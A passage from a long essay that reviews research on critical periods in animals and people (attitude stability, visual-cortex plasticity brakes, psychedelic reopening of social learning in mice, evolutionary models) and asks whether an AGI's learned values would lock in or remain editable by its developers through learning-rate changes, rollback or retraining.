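where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third overall. The important quantity is φ, the share of the weight that goes to the more recent answer. It equals 0.5 if everyone has settled and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

For most items φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the items showed no evidence of lasting change. One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes had been pure fluctuation, about 129 of the 257 would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.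 This share was below 1% on most items and never above 5%.

This seems to support P1 and P3, but only some attitudes followed the pattern that a critical period would produce. For example, only people aged 30 or younger showed evidence of lasting change in whether they thought people can be trusted and in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. Among the 108 items with any evidence of lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent age difference, and on eight items older people changed more. One of these was whether ageing parents should live with their children, a question that many people have little reason to think about at 20.

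Later work has mostly disputed how to describe the result. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same items panel by panel with a different statistical method. The settled account fitted better in 71% of 536 cases and the updating account in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objected that four years is too short and used panels that ran for up to 36 years. A model in which each person drifts steadily in some direction fitted better for 297 of 428 items, and one with fixed baselines fitted better for 112. The drift was slow, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

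Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because nearly every attitude changes a little and the useful question is how much. They pooled 609 items from seven panels in five countries and set aside random fluctuation. Change within individuals during the study accounted for a median of 9.4% of the remaining variation, and no more than 26% for any item. The rest came from differences between people that already existed at the start. Longer records of the same question usually showed more change than shorter ones, as one would expect if adults keep changing slowly.

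None of this shows that attitudes can no longer change, because an attitude can also stay the same when nothing has challenged it. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that most issues never become prominent enough to make people reconsider. Gay rights did become prominent during those years, as party leaders publicly changed their positions, and all six items on the subject showed lasting change. Support for a political party also showed lasting change in every age range. Vaisey and Kiley say that settled attitudes may still change if circumstances do, although they think the necessary circumstances are rare.

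Hubel and Wiesel could tell that the critical period closes because they disrupted the vision of kittens and adult cats in the same way. The surveys contain no such experiment. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old who both keep their views for four years have probably met different pressures, and neither has had their inborn rewards changed, as would happen if they suddenly gained a new appetite. Many of the survey items also measure something some way from worth in the sense of P3, such as how often someone goes to a bar or whether they think the government spends too much. Researchers would have to alter people's experiences or their plasticity to distinguish adults who cannot change from adults who have had no pressure to change.

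## How brains close critical periods, and how experiments reopen them

Neuroscientists can alter both experience and plasticity in rats and mice. They have done so mostly in the hope of treating brain disorders, but the experiments can also show whether learning itself closes a critical period or a separate process does. This bears on P2, the premise that closure happens in learners generally.

Most of the evidence concerns ocular dominance, the balance between the eyes. Hubel and Wiesel could shift this balance in kittens but hardly at all in adult cats.

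### How inhibition opens and closes the window

Some neurons in the cortex excite their neighbours, and others inhibit them, mostly by releasing a chemical called GABA. One inhibitory type, the parvalbumin cell (named after a protein it contains), fires very fast and matures late. In mice the visual window develops in roughly this order:

1. When the eyes first open, the parvalbumin cells are still weak, and closing one eye has little lasting effect on the cortex.
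2. Visual experience helps these cells mature. Once inhibition reaches a certain level, the window opens. A common explanation is that inhibition suppresses background activity, so that differences between the two eyes' signals can determine which connections grow stronger.
3. Inhibition keeps strengthening, other brakes on plasticity build up around the same cells, and the window closes.

In 2000 Michela Fagiolini and Takao Hensch reported on mice that lacked one of the enzymes for making GABA. Their critical period did not start on its own. Diazepam (Valium), which strengthens the effect of GABA, made them sensitive to a closed eye at any age. Those given the drug early in life were insensitive as adults, like ordinary mice. So age alone does not end the critical period, since a mouse that has not had one can still have it as an adult.

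The molecules that help to open a critical period also help to close it. *Chondroitin Sulfate Is Required for Onset and Offset of Critical Period Plasticity* describes mice that make too little chondroitin sulfate, a sugar chain that accumulates around parvalbumin cells. These cells responded weakly to visual input, and the critical period did not open properly. The protein Otx2 restored the opening. As Otx2 and chondroitin sulfate continued to accumulate, they also helped to close the critical period, and diazepam could substitute for them.

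Critical periods also close gradually. In *Age-Dependent Ocular Dominance Plasticity in Adult Mice*, Lehmann and Löwel (2008) closed one eye of mice of various ages. In juveniles, four days were enough to shift the balance between the eyes. At 90 to 100 days old, mice no longer responded to four days but responded strongly to seven. The effect of seven days was weaker at 109 to 158 days old, and in mice older than 208 days even two weeks had no effect. Testing only four days of eye closure would have put the end of plasticity months too early.

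### Nets, myelin and Lynx1

As the critical period for vision closes, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a *perineuronal net* forms around certain neurons, mainly parvalbumin cells. Pizzorusso, Medini and colleagues (2002) found in *Reactivation of ocular dominance plasticity in the adult visual cortex* that rearing rats in the dark delayed the formation of these nets. Visual experience therefore helps close the critical period. What the animal learns might itself prevent further change, or seeing might trigger the growth of a separate brake on change.

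Researchers injected adult rats with chondroitinase, an enzyme that breaks down chondroitin sulfate, and closed one eye. The cortex shifted towards the open eye, which does not happen in untreated adult rats. The treated rats had already gone through their critical period with normal vision, so their earlier learning had not made the cortex permanently unable to change.

The review *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* describes the shift as modest. It is also unclear how the nets restrain plasticity. In 2025, *Differential impacts of germline and adult aggrecan knockout in PV+ neurons* reported that adult mice regained plasticity when researchers deleted aggrecan, a main component of the nets, from parvalbumin cells alone. But in recordings from brain slices, the cells' own electrical behaviour was unexpectedly unchanged without aggrecan. Nets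 may need to surround only a few cells to have an effect. In the one rat examined for *Distribution of N-Acetylgalactosamine-Positive Perineuronal Nets in the Macaque Brain*, they surrounded about 3.5% of neurons in the primary visual cortex.

Myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, is another brake on plasticity. Some of its proteins bind to the Nogo receptor on neurons and inhibit the growth of new connections. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists this signal with perineuronal nets and a third brake, Lynx1, and notes that lifting any of the three can restore ocular dominance plasticity in adults.

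Lynx1 is a protein that makes certain receptors less responsive to acetylcholine, a chemical the brain releases when an animal is alert or paying attention. Its level in the mouse visual cortex rises as the critical period ends. Hirofumi Morishita and colleagues showed in 2010 that in adult mice without the Lynx1 gene, the visual cortex still shifts its responses toward the open eye after the other is briefly closed. These mice also regained normal acuity in an eye that had been closed since youth, once it was reopened. Because they had never had Lynx1, their critical period had stayed open rather than reopened. Physostigmine, a drug that slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, provides a better test of reopening. It also restores plasticity in ordinary adult mice, according to *Evolution and Medical Significance of LU Domain−Containing Proteins*.

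The antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) has a similar effect. In 2008 José Fernando Maya Vetencourt and colleagues gave it to adult rats for several weeks, after which closing one eye shifted the cortex as it would in a young rat. Fluoxetine and chondroitinase, the enzyme that digests sugar chains, may remove the same restraint on plasticity. In *Chondroitinase and Antidepressants Promote Plasticity by Releasing TRKB from Dephosphorylating Control* (2021), Lesnikova, Casarotto and colleagues found that chondroitinase reopens the visual critical period only if parvalbumin cells have a working TRKB receptor, which responds to a growth factor. The nets normally suppress this receptor through another protein, and antidepressants can also lift that suppression.

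Keeping adult rodents in darkness and then returning them to light restores plasticity without drugs. *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults* traces this effect to MMP-9, an enzyme the animals produce themselves, which cuts the material around synapses.

One comparable result concerns imprinting. Shinji Yamaguchi and colleagues reported in 2012 that training a chick to follow an object makes thyroid hormone flow into its brain, and that the hormone starts the sensitive period. Giving the hormone to chicks whose sensitive period had ended without imprinting reopened it, and the chicks could then imprint. Because these chicks had no earlier attachment, the experiment doesn't show whether the hormone would loosen an existing one.

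### Social reward in adult mice

Vision is very different from values. The reopening experiments that come closest to values are from Gül Dölen's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, and they study how mice learn from the reward of company. In *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019) first let each mouse explore a box with a different kind of bedding on each side. The mouse then spent 24 hours with its cage mates on one bedding and 24 hours alone on the other. If it had learned to associate the bedding it had shared with company, it spent more time on that bedding back in the box than it had before.

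Researchers tested mice at fourteen ages between 21 and 112 days, each mouse only once. The preference for the social bedding was strongest at 42 days, about when mice become sexually mature, and had disappeared in males by 98 days. Females followed much the same course. The effect was small even at its peak, when juveniles spent roughly a fifth more time on the social bedding than they had at first.

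The adults could still learn from other rewards. When the reward was cocaine instead of company, 98-day-old mice learned to prefer the bedding associated with it as readily as 42-day-old mice did. The decline in learning was specific to social reward, so this case is weak evidence that value learning in general shuts down.

Nardou and colleagues traced the change to the nucleus accumbens, a brain region important for reward learning. In young mice, the hormone oxytocin causes a lasting weakening of certain synapses there. By 90 days of age, oxytocin had much less effect, although a similar process triggered by serotonin had not declined. MDMA (ecstasy) causes the brain to release oxytocin, so the researchers gave adult mice a single dose and tested them two days later, after the drug had cleared. The mice learned to prefer the social bedding again. This ability returned within six hours of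 the dose, lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented its return, and stimulating the oxytocin fibres in the nucleus accumbens with light for half an hour restored it without MDMA. Mice that spent the first three hours after the MDMA injection alone did not regain the ability.

Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, repeated the experiment with four other drugs. All four reopened the critical period, and it stayed open longer after drugs whose effects last longer in people.

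| Drug | Social reward learning in adult mice | Immediate effects in people |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | Present at 2 days, absent at 1 week | 30–120 minutes |
| Psilocybin | Present at 2 weeks, absent at 3 weeks | 3–6 hours |
| MDMA | Present at 2 weeks, absent at 4 weeks | 3–6 hours |
| LSD | Present at 3 weeks, absent at 4 weeks | 8–10 hours |
| Ibogaine | Still present at 4 weeks | 36–72 hours |

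The drugs act on different receptors, and blocking the serotonin receptor that LSD and psilocybin needed did not change the effects of MDMA or ketamine. But all of them altered how readily synapses could change, which neuroscientists call *metaplasticity*. The synapses' baseline activity stayed the same, but afterwards oxytocin could weaken them again. This is closer to raising a neural network's learning rate than to editing what it has learned. Nardou and colleagues also compared gene activity in open and closed states and found 65 genes whose activity differed, many of them involved in the mesh around cells. Because that mesh also restrains plasticity in the visual cortex, they speculate that psychedelics might be a "master key" to many critical periods, including imprinting in geese.

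The adult mice may still have been able to learn from social reward. Nardou and colleagues point out that mice play less and fight more as they mature, and that the test combines liking company with disliking isolation. An adult that ignores the social bedding may be unable to learn from company, which in Byrnes's terms would mean that the value function has lost plasticity for this kind of reward. Or it may find company less rewarding than it used to, which would mean that the Steering Subsystem has reduced the reward and the value function has correctly followed the change. The second possibility would not be evidence for lock-in. The oxytocin results don't show which explanation is right, because oxytocin could affect either the reward or the learning.

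### A failed replication, and the evidence from people

In *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior* (Lu, White and colleagues, 2025), five laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area jointly tested several claims about psilocybin. Three found the same age pattern as Dölen's group: mice aged 34 to 41 days learned to prefer the social bedding, and mice aged 88 to 106 days did not. The other two found no robust learning even in juveniles. The three successful laboratories then gave adults psilocybin or salt water four days before the training. In all three, neither group learned to prefer the social bedding.

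This is a serious failure to replicate, since on the earlier results the window should still have been open at four days. But Lu and colleagues used a simplified version of the test and 2 mg of psilocybin per kilogram of body weight, nearly seven times the dose in the 2023 experiment. Perhaps the higher dose works differently. The drug was certainly active, because it made mice in every laboratory twitch their heads, the usual sign of a psychedelic effect. The result doesn't bear directly on MDMA, for which the evidence about oxytocin is more detailed. For now, there is some independent evidence that adult mice lose this kind of learning, but an independent attempt to show that psilocybin restores it has failed.

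The result may not apply to people either. The pharmacologist Clinton Canal cautioned in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, that people may not have the same critical period for social learning as mice. Most of the human evidence comes from trials of MDMA combined with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. *MDMA-assisted therapy* reports that in the Phase 3 trials, symptoms fell further and for longer with this treatment than with therapy and a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless declined to approve the treatment in August 2024 and asked for another trial. Nardou and colleagues suggest that the drug may help by reopening social reward learning, which would strengthen the bond between patient and therapist. But the trials measured symptoms, which could improve for other reasons, such as the patient being less afraid while recalling the trauma.

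### Closure as a setting

Much of what closes the critical period in the visual cortex is machinery dedicated to limiting change. Adult animals keep producing the protein Lynx1 and maintaining perineuronal nets around neurons, and when experimenters interfere with these, the cortex can change again. A brain-like AGI would have no counterpart to these nets unless its designers wrote one.

The drug experiments support the same conclusion, if their results are correct. In mice given MDMA or LSD, the window closed again within weeks, although the mice had not gone through the bedding training in the meantime. They may have learned something about company from living with cage mates, but a simpler explanation is that their brains returned to their usual adult state once the drug's effects wore off.

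This weakens the mechanism route to P2 without refuting it. Nobody has lifted every brake at once, and chondroitinase has only a modest effect, so learning itself may also help close critical periods. In *The evolution of sensitive periods beyond early ontogeny*, Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis describe experimental reopening as possible for specific experiences in certain species, which is far short of a general method. Brakes also take resources to build and maintain, so evolution has probably favoured them for a reason, and developers of machines might have a similar reason to add their own.

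The same brakes may also limit plasticity outside the senses. *An Adolescent Sensitive Period for Social Dominance Hierarchy Plasticity* reports that forcing a mouse to lose contests changes its rank more readily in adolescence than in adulthood, and that mice without Lynx1 keep this susceptibility as adults. Social rank is closer to a value than the balance between two eyes is, though it is not a value either.

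### Reopening a window without reversing what came through it

Someone who expects lock-in could argue that reopening a critical period only allows new learning and doesn't remove what the animal learned the first time. The best evidence for this comes from amblyopia, the poor vision that remains in an eye after early deprivation, even once the eye is open and healthy.

*The distinct role of NR2B subunit in the enhancement of visual plasticity* describes mice that grew up with one eye closed from the age of 21 days. As adults, some received magnesium, which restores plasticity in the visual cortex. These mice did not recover when the researchers only opened the closed eye, and magnesium alone seemed to make the imbalance between the eyes slightly worse. The balance returned to normal only when the researchers also closed the good eye for two weeks, which forced the mice to rely on the weak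 one. Closing the good eye without magnesium helped a little.

With the right experience, reversal can be thorough. Pizzorusso and Berardi (2006), in *Structural and functional recovery from early monocular deprivation in adult rats*, combined chondroitinase with closing the good eye. They reported complete recovery of ocular dominance, acuity and the density of dendritic spines, the small protrusions where neurons receive signals. Recovery doesn't always require a drug. In *Environmental Enrichment Promotes Plasticity and Visual Acuity Recovery*, adult rats with one amblyopic eye lost the use of the other and then spent three weeks in standard or enriched housing. The enriched group reached an acuity of 0.93 cycles per degree (a measure of the finest stripes they could resolve), about the same as rats with normal vision (0.90) and well above the standard group (0.65).

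Some damage lasts longer. When one eye is closed early in life, the nerve fibres that carry its signals to the cortex lose many of their branches. *Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses* found that a period in darkness helped the cortex of amblyopic cats respond to the weak eye again, but did not restore the shape of those fibres. An artificial network would have a similar problem if its designers had deleted connections that it later needed. The comparison would be weaker if the network still had all its connections but their strengths were wrong.

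Studies of fear are a better guide than studies of vision to how animals learn what things are worth. Adult rats that learn to fear a sound can later learn that it is harmless, but the old fear usually survives and can return. In very young rats, the same later experience seems to erase it. Nadine Gogolla and colleagues reported in 2009 that dissolving the nets in the amygdala, a region central to fear, made adult fears erasable too, but only if the rats acquired them after the treatment. If the comparison holds, restoring an AGI's plasticity after its values had formed would do less to make them erasable than restoring it beforehand.

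Greater plasticity can also strengthen an existing memory. In *Acute psilocybin or ethocybin leads to a sustained increase in Pavlovian aversion* (2026), male mice learned to associate a sound and a place with electric shocks, received psilocybin the next day and were tested three days later. They froze in fear for longer than mice that had not received the drug. The experiment did not concern a critical period, and psilocybin does more than affect plasticity, but the result is a reason not to assume that such drugs erase memories.

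So a high learning rate may be necessary for a late reward edit, but not enough on its own. If programmers restored the tidy robot's plasticity and changed nothing else, it would keep learning from the old rule, perhaps faster. The new rule has to give the robot experiences that count against its old values, as closing the good eye did for the mice, and those experiences have to continue long enough for the robot to learn from them.

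## Why evolution closes plasticity, and which reasons carry over to machines

If plasticity had no drawbacks or limits, animals should evolve to stay as plastic as possible all their lives, as Fawcett and Frankenhuis point out in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* (2015). Biologists mostly give three reasons why they don't: plasticity takes resources to maintain, its benefits come early in life, and an animal that already knows its surroundings gains little from further learning. These reasons carry over to machines only if an AGI's developers face similar pressures.

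### The price of staying plastic

Fawcett and Frankenhuis cite an experiment in which fruit fly larvae from lines bred for better learning survived less well under competition. They call this a "start-up cost", which comes from having the machinery for learning at all. "Running costs" arise only when an animal uses that machinery. In adult flies, for example, forming and keeping long-term memories appears to reduce resistance to starvation and drying out.

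These experiments show that learning well or remembering places a burden on an animal, but the explanation needs evidence that staying plastic burdens an adult more than stopping would. A burden that is the same at every age makes plasticity less worthwhile at every age. To end a critical period, the burden would have to grow as the animal matures, or the benefit would have to fall below it. In 2015 Fawcett and Frankenhuis knew of no evolutionary model in which the burden of plasticity changed with age. A full account would also have to subtract the upkeep of the brakes on plasticity from whatever the animal gains by ending it.

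For a machine, the main drawback of learning is the extra computing power it takes. An ordinary neural network runs once to produce an output. To learn from the result, it must also run backwards through its layers to calculate how each parameter should change. As a rule of thumb, the whole process takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing the output alone, and it needs more memory. A company that runs many copies of a finished model can save a lot of money by switching learning off, and companies generally run language models with it off.

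However, switching learning off does not make the parameters harder to change. If the tidy robot's programmers had frozen its value function to save electricity, they could unfreeze it later and pay for the extra computation until the new rule had taken effect. Running costs therefore carry over to machines only as a reason to pause learning, not as a reason to make it impossible. Start-up costs hardly carry over, because a network has no separate tissue for learning to keep alive.

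Plasticity also lets an animal learn the wrong thing. A cuckoo grows up in the nest of another species, and if it imprinted sexually on its nest-mates it would later court the wrong birds. Fawcett and Frankenhuis argue that natural selection should switch off sexual imprinting in such birds until they leave the nest. This reason carries over to machines, because one that never stops learning can learn from a broken sensor or from someone who tampers with its reward. Designers may also have their own reasons to freeze its values. But the cuckoo should still be able to imprint once the evidence is good. The argument therefore supports blocking a machine's learning in conditions its designers don't trust, but not ending it permanently.

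### Deadlines and single lives

Following a parent helps a bird most while it is small, inexperienced and easy to catch, and much less once it can defend itself. A gosling that took three weeks to decide whom to follow might die in the first week. Natural selection for late changes is also generally weaker, because fewer animals live long enough to benefit from them. For example, an animal near the end of its reproductive life has little to gain from changing its mate preferences.

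Bodies also take time to build. Fawcett and Frankenhuis describe a 2011 model in which a young animal does not know whether its surroundings are safe or dangerous, and each calls for a different body, such as a fast one or a heavily armoured one. At each step, the animal can either look for evidence or build a little more of its body. The best strategy is to look first and build afterwards. Near maturity, too few steps remain to build a different body, so new evidence would be of little use even if the animal could still learn from it.

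An AGI's developers also have deadlines, since they may want to release a product before a competitor does. But a machine that misses a deadline doesn't die, and its makers can try again. They can save its parameters to a file and start as many copies as their computers can run. For example, before changing the tidy robot's rule, the programmers could train a copy of the robot under the new rule in a simulated house and check whether it still tries to clear the carpet. If it did, they could delete it and try a different rule or a higher learning rate on another copy.

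The programmers could also restore a file saved before the robot developed the unwanted value, then continue its training under the new rule. For a gosling attached to a boot, this would be like returning to the hours before it saw the boot. If no suitable file existed, they could retrain the robot from the beginning. Neither method requires the year-old robot to be plastic, so a critical period would not prevent either from working.

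Rolling the robot back by a year would erase what it had learned about the house since then, including where the mugs go. If its value function and world-model had separate parameters, the programmers might be able to restore the old value function and keep the current world-model. This would be harder if the two shared parameters. Retraining a large AGI from the beginning might take months and cost so much that its developers would settle for a partial repair. They would also need to know that something was wrong, have a file old enough to help, and have enough control over the machine to replace it.

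Evolution can also favor developmental systems with failures that AGI developers couldn't accept. In *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* (2019), Frankenhuis and Walasek explain that natural selection depends on how well a developmental system does across all the individuals it produces. A system that produces aggressive male elephant seals can spread even though fighting kills some of them, because the winners father so many pups. Similarly, an imprinting rule can spread if it gives nearly every gosling the right mother, even if a few follow boots instead. But if an AGI's learning schedule locked in the wrong value, every copy of that AGI would have it.

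Machines are largely free of the pressure for early commitment, as long as their makers can copy, restore and replace them. Developers may still be in a hurry, but that alone gives them little reason to make a finished machine uneditable.

### How certainty weakens each new cue

Plasticity is useful to an animal only if its surroundings are uncertain and it can learn about them from experience. For example, storms in Oklahoma kill soapberry bugs at random, so the ratio of males to females varies, and males adjust how much they guard their mates according to how many rivals they meet. In Florida the ratio is stable, and males guard their mates a fixed amount even when researchers vary the ratio in the laboratory.

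Experience also reduces uncertainty within a single life. Suppose a young animal is born into an environment that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. It receives a series of cues, such as the presence or absence of a predator's smell, and each cue is right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each cue that points to danger triples the odds of danger (0.75/0.25 = 3).

| Cues pointing to danger | Odds of danger | Belief in danger | Change from the last cue |
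|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | – |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 0.964 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.024 |

The fourth cue is as reliable as the first but changes the animal's belief only about a tenth as much. The animal has no brake on its learning and applies the same rule every time. If a fifth cue points to safety, the odds fall back to 27 to 1 and the animal's belief to 0.964. A researcher who saw only these small changes might conclude that a critical period had ended.

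A longer test would show otherwise. The second contrary cue lowers the belief to 0.90, the third to 0.75, the fourth to 0.5 and the fifth to 0.25. The effect of each cue grows until the fourth. Lehmann and Löwel found a similar delay in adult mice, which did not respond to four days of eye closure but did respond to seven. If an AGI's values changed in this way, programmers who checked them soon after a reward edit might decide too early that it had failed.

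The animal can also allow for change. Suppose that before it takes the first contrary cue into account, it allows a 10% chance that its environment has just switched. Its belief in danger then falls from 0.988 to

0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.890

and the cue lowers it further, to 0.73. With the same allowance, a second contrary cue brings it down to 0.42, so the animal now thinks safety more likely. Without the allowance, that would have taken five cues. If the animal had made the allowance at every step from birth, no number of agreeing cues could have raised its belief above about 0.95.

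### What the evolutionary models predict

Biologists have built this reasoning into models of development. Sensitive periods can emerge from these models without being assumed, as *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* explains. The modeller specifies how environments vary, how reliable cues are and how well each kind of body does in each environment. The animal starts with an inherited expectation that represents the conditions its ancestors met. A computer then usually works backwards from the end of development to find the animal's best choice in every possible situation.

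In *The evolution of sensitive periods in a model of incremental development*, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2016) gave simulated animals free but imperfect cues about their environment at every step, so they could keep learning while they built their bodies. An animal gained fitness for each piece that suited the environment and lost fitness for each that didn't. The animals became less sensitive to cues over time, and some eventually ignored them entirely. This happened sooner when cues were more reliable, and in animals whose cues happened to agree. Sensitive periods rarely depended on age alone.

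Some of the animals kept building the same body even after they had come to think the other environment was more likely. Further progress on a nearly complete body could bring such a large benefit, if that body turned out to suit the environment, that it was a better choice than a first step towards the alternative. To an outside observer, these animals would have seemed unable to learn, although their estimates had changed.

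Fawcett and Frankenhuis argue that plasticity should be expected to decline by default when environments are stable. The exception is an animal whose early experience contradicts what it inherited. In models with only two possible environments, this conflict can make the animal less certain at first, so its sensitivity rises before it falls. The exception may be an artefact of having so few environments. Judy Stamps and V. V. Krishnan modelled 100 and found that uncertainty always fell fastest at the start. *Age-dependent declines in plasticity as the 'default option' for behavioral development* likewise reports that the effect of a given experience virtually always declines with age. English and colleagues set no fixed deadline in their model and let animals choose when to mature, yet early experience still mattered most. Falling uncertainty can therefore reduce plasticity even without a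 deadline.

Plasticity can also decline when maintaining it doesn't reduce an animal's fitness. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021) assumed this in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, and also assumed that each animal's environment stayed the same throughout development. Over 20 steps, the reliability of cues rose from 55% to 95%, fell from 95% to 55%, or rose and then fell. To measure plasticity, they simulated identical twins, separated them at different ages, gave them opposite cues from then on, and compared them as adults. The more the adults differed, the more plastic they had been when separated.

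Plasticity tended towards zero by the end of development under all three patterns, but it could peak around the middle if the cues became more reliable for at least part of development. This peak appeared only when the researchers measured the difference between the twins relative to the largest difference still possible at the age of separation. In absolute terms, early separation always had the largest effect, because it left the twins more time to develop differently.

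### Environments that keep changing

A late reward edit changes the conditions under which an agent learns, so models with a stable environment leave out the most relevant case. *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022) modelled an environment that could switch between two states at any time. Development lasted 10 steps, the chance of a switch at each step ranged from 10% to 45%, and cues were between 55% and 95% reliable. Animals could change the direction of their development at any point, but they could not undo earlier development.

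Sensitive periods evolved in many versions of this model, but critical periods never did. Whenever plasticity evolved, some of it remained at the end of development. When the environment switched often, plasticity peaked at the end, because the latest cues best predicted the conditions an adult would meet. When switches were rare, the peak could come at the start, halfway through or near the end, depending mostly on how reliable the cues were. In a narrow range of conditions, the animals did best with no plasticity at any age. In these cases, one environment was more common than the other and either the cues were poor or adulthood was long, so always preparing for the common environment was a good strategy.

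The result is less reassuring than the title suggests, because Walasek and colleagues assumed that animals cannot change at all once they are adults. Their model shows that plasticity should last until maturity in a changing environment, but it can't show that plasticity should last for life. A model by Fischer and colleagues is better suited to that question, since its animals can adjust throughout their lives, with a penalty for each adjustment. Their plasticity was greatest early in life, and a moderate amount persisted into later life if the environment was likely enough to change.

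Some real animals follow this pattern. In the African cichlid fish *Astatotilapia burtoni*, a dominant male may lose his position at any time, partly because dominant males grow more slowly than other males and are easier for predators to see. Males of all ages change their behaviour and reproductive physiology within minutes of a change in their group. Poor information can also keep plasticity high. Rats raised in constant white noise, which masks other sounds, keep an immature auditory system well past the age when their critical period normally ends.

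Plasticity can even rise late in development. Walasek and colleagues, in their review of sensitive periods after early life, describe guinea pigs whose stress and aggression as adults depend more on their housing in adolescence than at any other stage. The guinea pig's wild ancestor lives in populations whose size and make-up change drastically from year to year, so a young animal may learn most about its future rivals shortly before it has to compete with them. Female water fleas mature at a much smaller size if they detect predators just before they start to reproduce than if they detect them earlier or never. Maturing at a smaller size lets them release their young before being eaten.

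These explanations are easier to propose than to test. Researchers who raised Amazon mollies, small fish that naturally produce clones, in nearly identical, safe tanks expected the fish to be most plastic at the beginning, but the fish became more plastic during their first weeks. The researchers suggested that the fish inherit an expectation of danger, which the safe tanks contradicted. That may be right, but almost any timing can fit the theory if researchers can choose the inherited expectation after seeing the result. Fruit flies bred under conditions that made learning useful evolved to learn better, but as far as Walasek and colleagues know, nobody has yet made a sensitive period evolve in the laboratory.

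The models also leave out the best-studied critical period, the one for ocular dominance. According to Frankenhuis and Walasek, all the models they know of concern conditions that vary between individuals or generations. Ocular dominance depends on an experience that nearly every kitten has, seeing with two working eyes. The models may therefore explain why a guinea pig remains sensitive to its companions, but not why closing one eye stops altering a cat's visual cortex after a certain age.

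### What happens to a learner that expects edits

Any learner that combines evidence by Bayes' rule tends to revise its beliefs less as it becomes more certain, so this reason for closure carries over to machines more directly than cost or timing. But as Walasek and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper, the simulated animals already know the best response to each environment and only have to find out which one they are in. The tidy robot's value function, by contrast, estimates how much reward to expect and contains no belief about which reward rule the programmers are using.

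How quickly that estimate can change depends on how the robot weights old and new evenings. Suppose the estimate is the simple average of the rewards that followed a clear carpet over 365 evenings. The first evening under the new rule makes up only 1/366 of the average, and the estimate needs 365 evenings under that rule to get halfway to its new level. This is closure by accumulated experience, with no brake, much like the fourth cue in the Bayesian example. If the robot instead moves its estimate 5% of the way towards each evening's result, the estimate gets halfway in about 14 evenings, however old the robot is. Programmers commonly use a fixed step when they expect rewards to change.

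Programmers also have an advantage over evolution because they know when the edit will happen. An animal has to infer from unreliable cues that its environment has changed, and the 10% allowance is a guess about how often that occurs. The robot's programmers could raise its learning rate when they make the edit and lower it again once the value function had adjusted.

Staying responsive has a disadvantage, though. An animal that allows for a 10% chance of a switch lowers its belief from 0.988 to 0.73 after one contrary cue, even if the cue is wrong. A robot that learns quickly from the new rule will also learn quickly from a faulty camera, and its new learning may interfere with skills it should keep. Developers who expect to make few edits may reasonably accept a slower learner. That would slow late edits but not make them impossible.

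Certainty therefore carries over to machines as a reason for slower learning, but it only weakly supports lock-in, because the same reasoning that favours low plasticity in a stable environment favours higher plasticity after a change. Certainty also doesn't explain how adult brains lose plasticity. If accumulated certainty alone limited plasticity in an adult rat's visual cortex, dissolving the perineuronal nets should have made little difference. Evolution may have built a physical brake that takes effect at about the age when more learning usually stops being worthwhile.

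### Plasticity beyond the learning rate

A sceptic could reply that programmers who control the learning rate don't control everything that makes a machine plastic. Adagrad, an established method for training neural networks, divides each parameter's step by a quantity that grows with that parameter's past corrections, so the steps get smaller over time even if the programmers never change the learning rate. A network may also become harder to train for reasons nobody planned.

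An agent's own behaviour can also limit what it learns. Fawcett and Frankenhuis note that animals often have to look for cues, so how much they explore affects how much they can learn, as with the chicks that avoid unfamiliar objects. Suppose a new rule rewards the robot for asking before it tidies. If the robot has learned to expect no reward from asking, it may never ask and never receive the reward. Its value function could then stay the same even if it were fully plastic, and a higher learning rate would not help, because the robot would have no relevant experience to learn from.

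The objection is right that no single setting controls plasticity, which makes it less certain that programmers could simply turn learning back up. They would first have to find out what was preventing the change. They could reset the record if the cause was Adagrad's record of past corrections, or make the robot ask for a few evenings if it was a lack of exploration. The objection is weaker against rollback, because a copy from before the old values formed would need only as much plasticity as it had the first time.

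## The stability–plasticity tradeoff in brains and machines

An AGI's makers can avoid most of the pressures that favour the closing of critical periods in animals, because they can buy more computing and restore an old copy. They can't so easily avoid the risk that new learning will damage old learning. Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, named this problem the *stability–plasticity dilemma* in 1980. He explained in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (1984) that a learner has to ignore changes in its surroundings that don't affect its success, yet adapt quickly to those that do. For example, how adults reach for things they see stays the same for years, but remains plastic enough to adapt rapidly if they put on prisms that invert their view.

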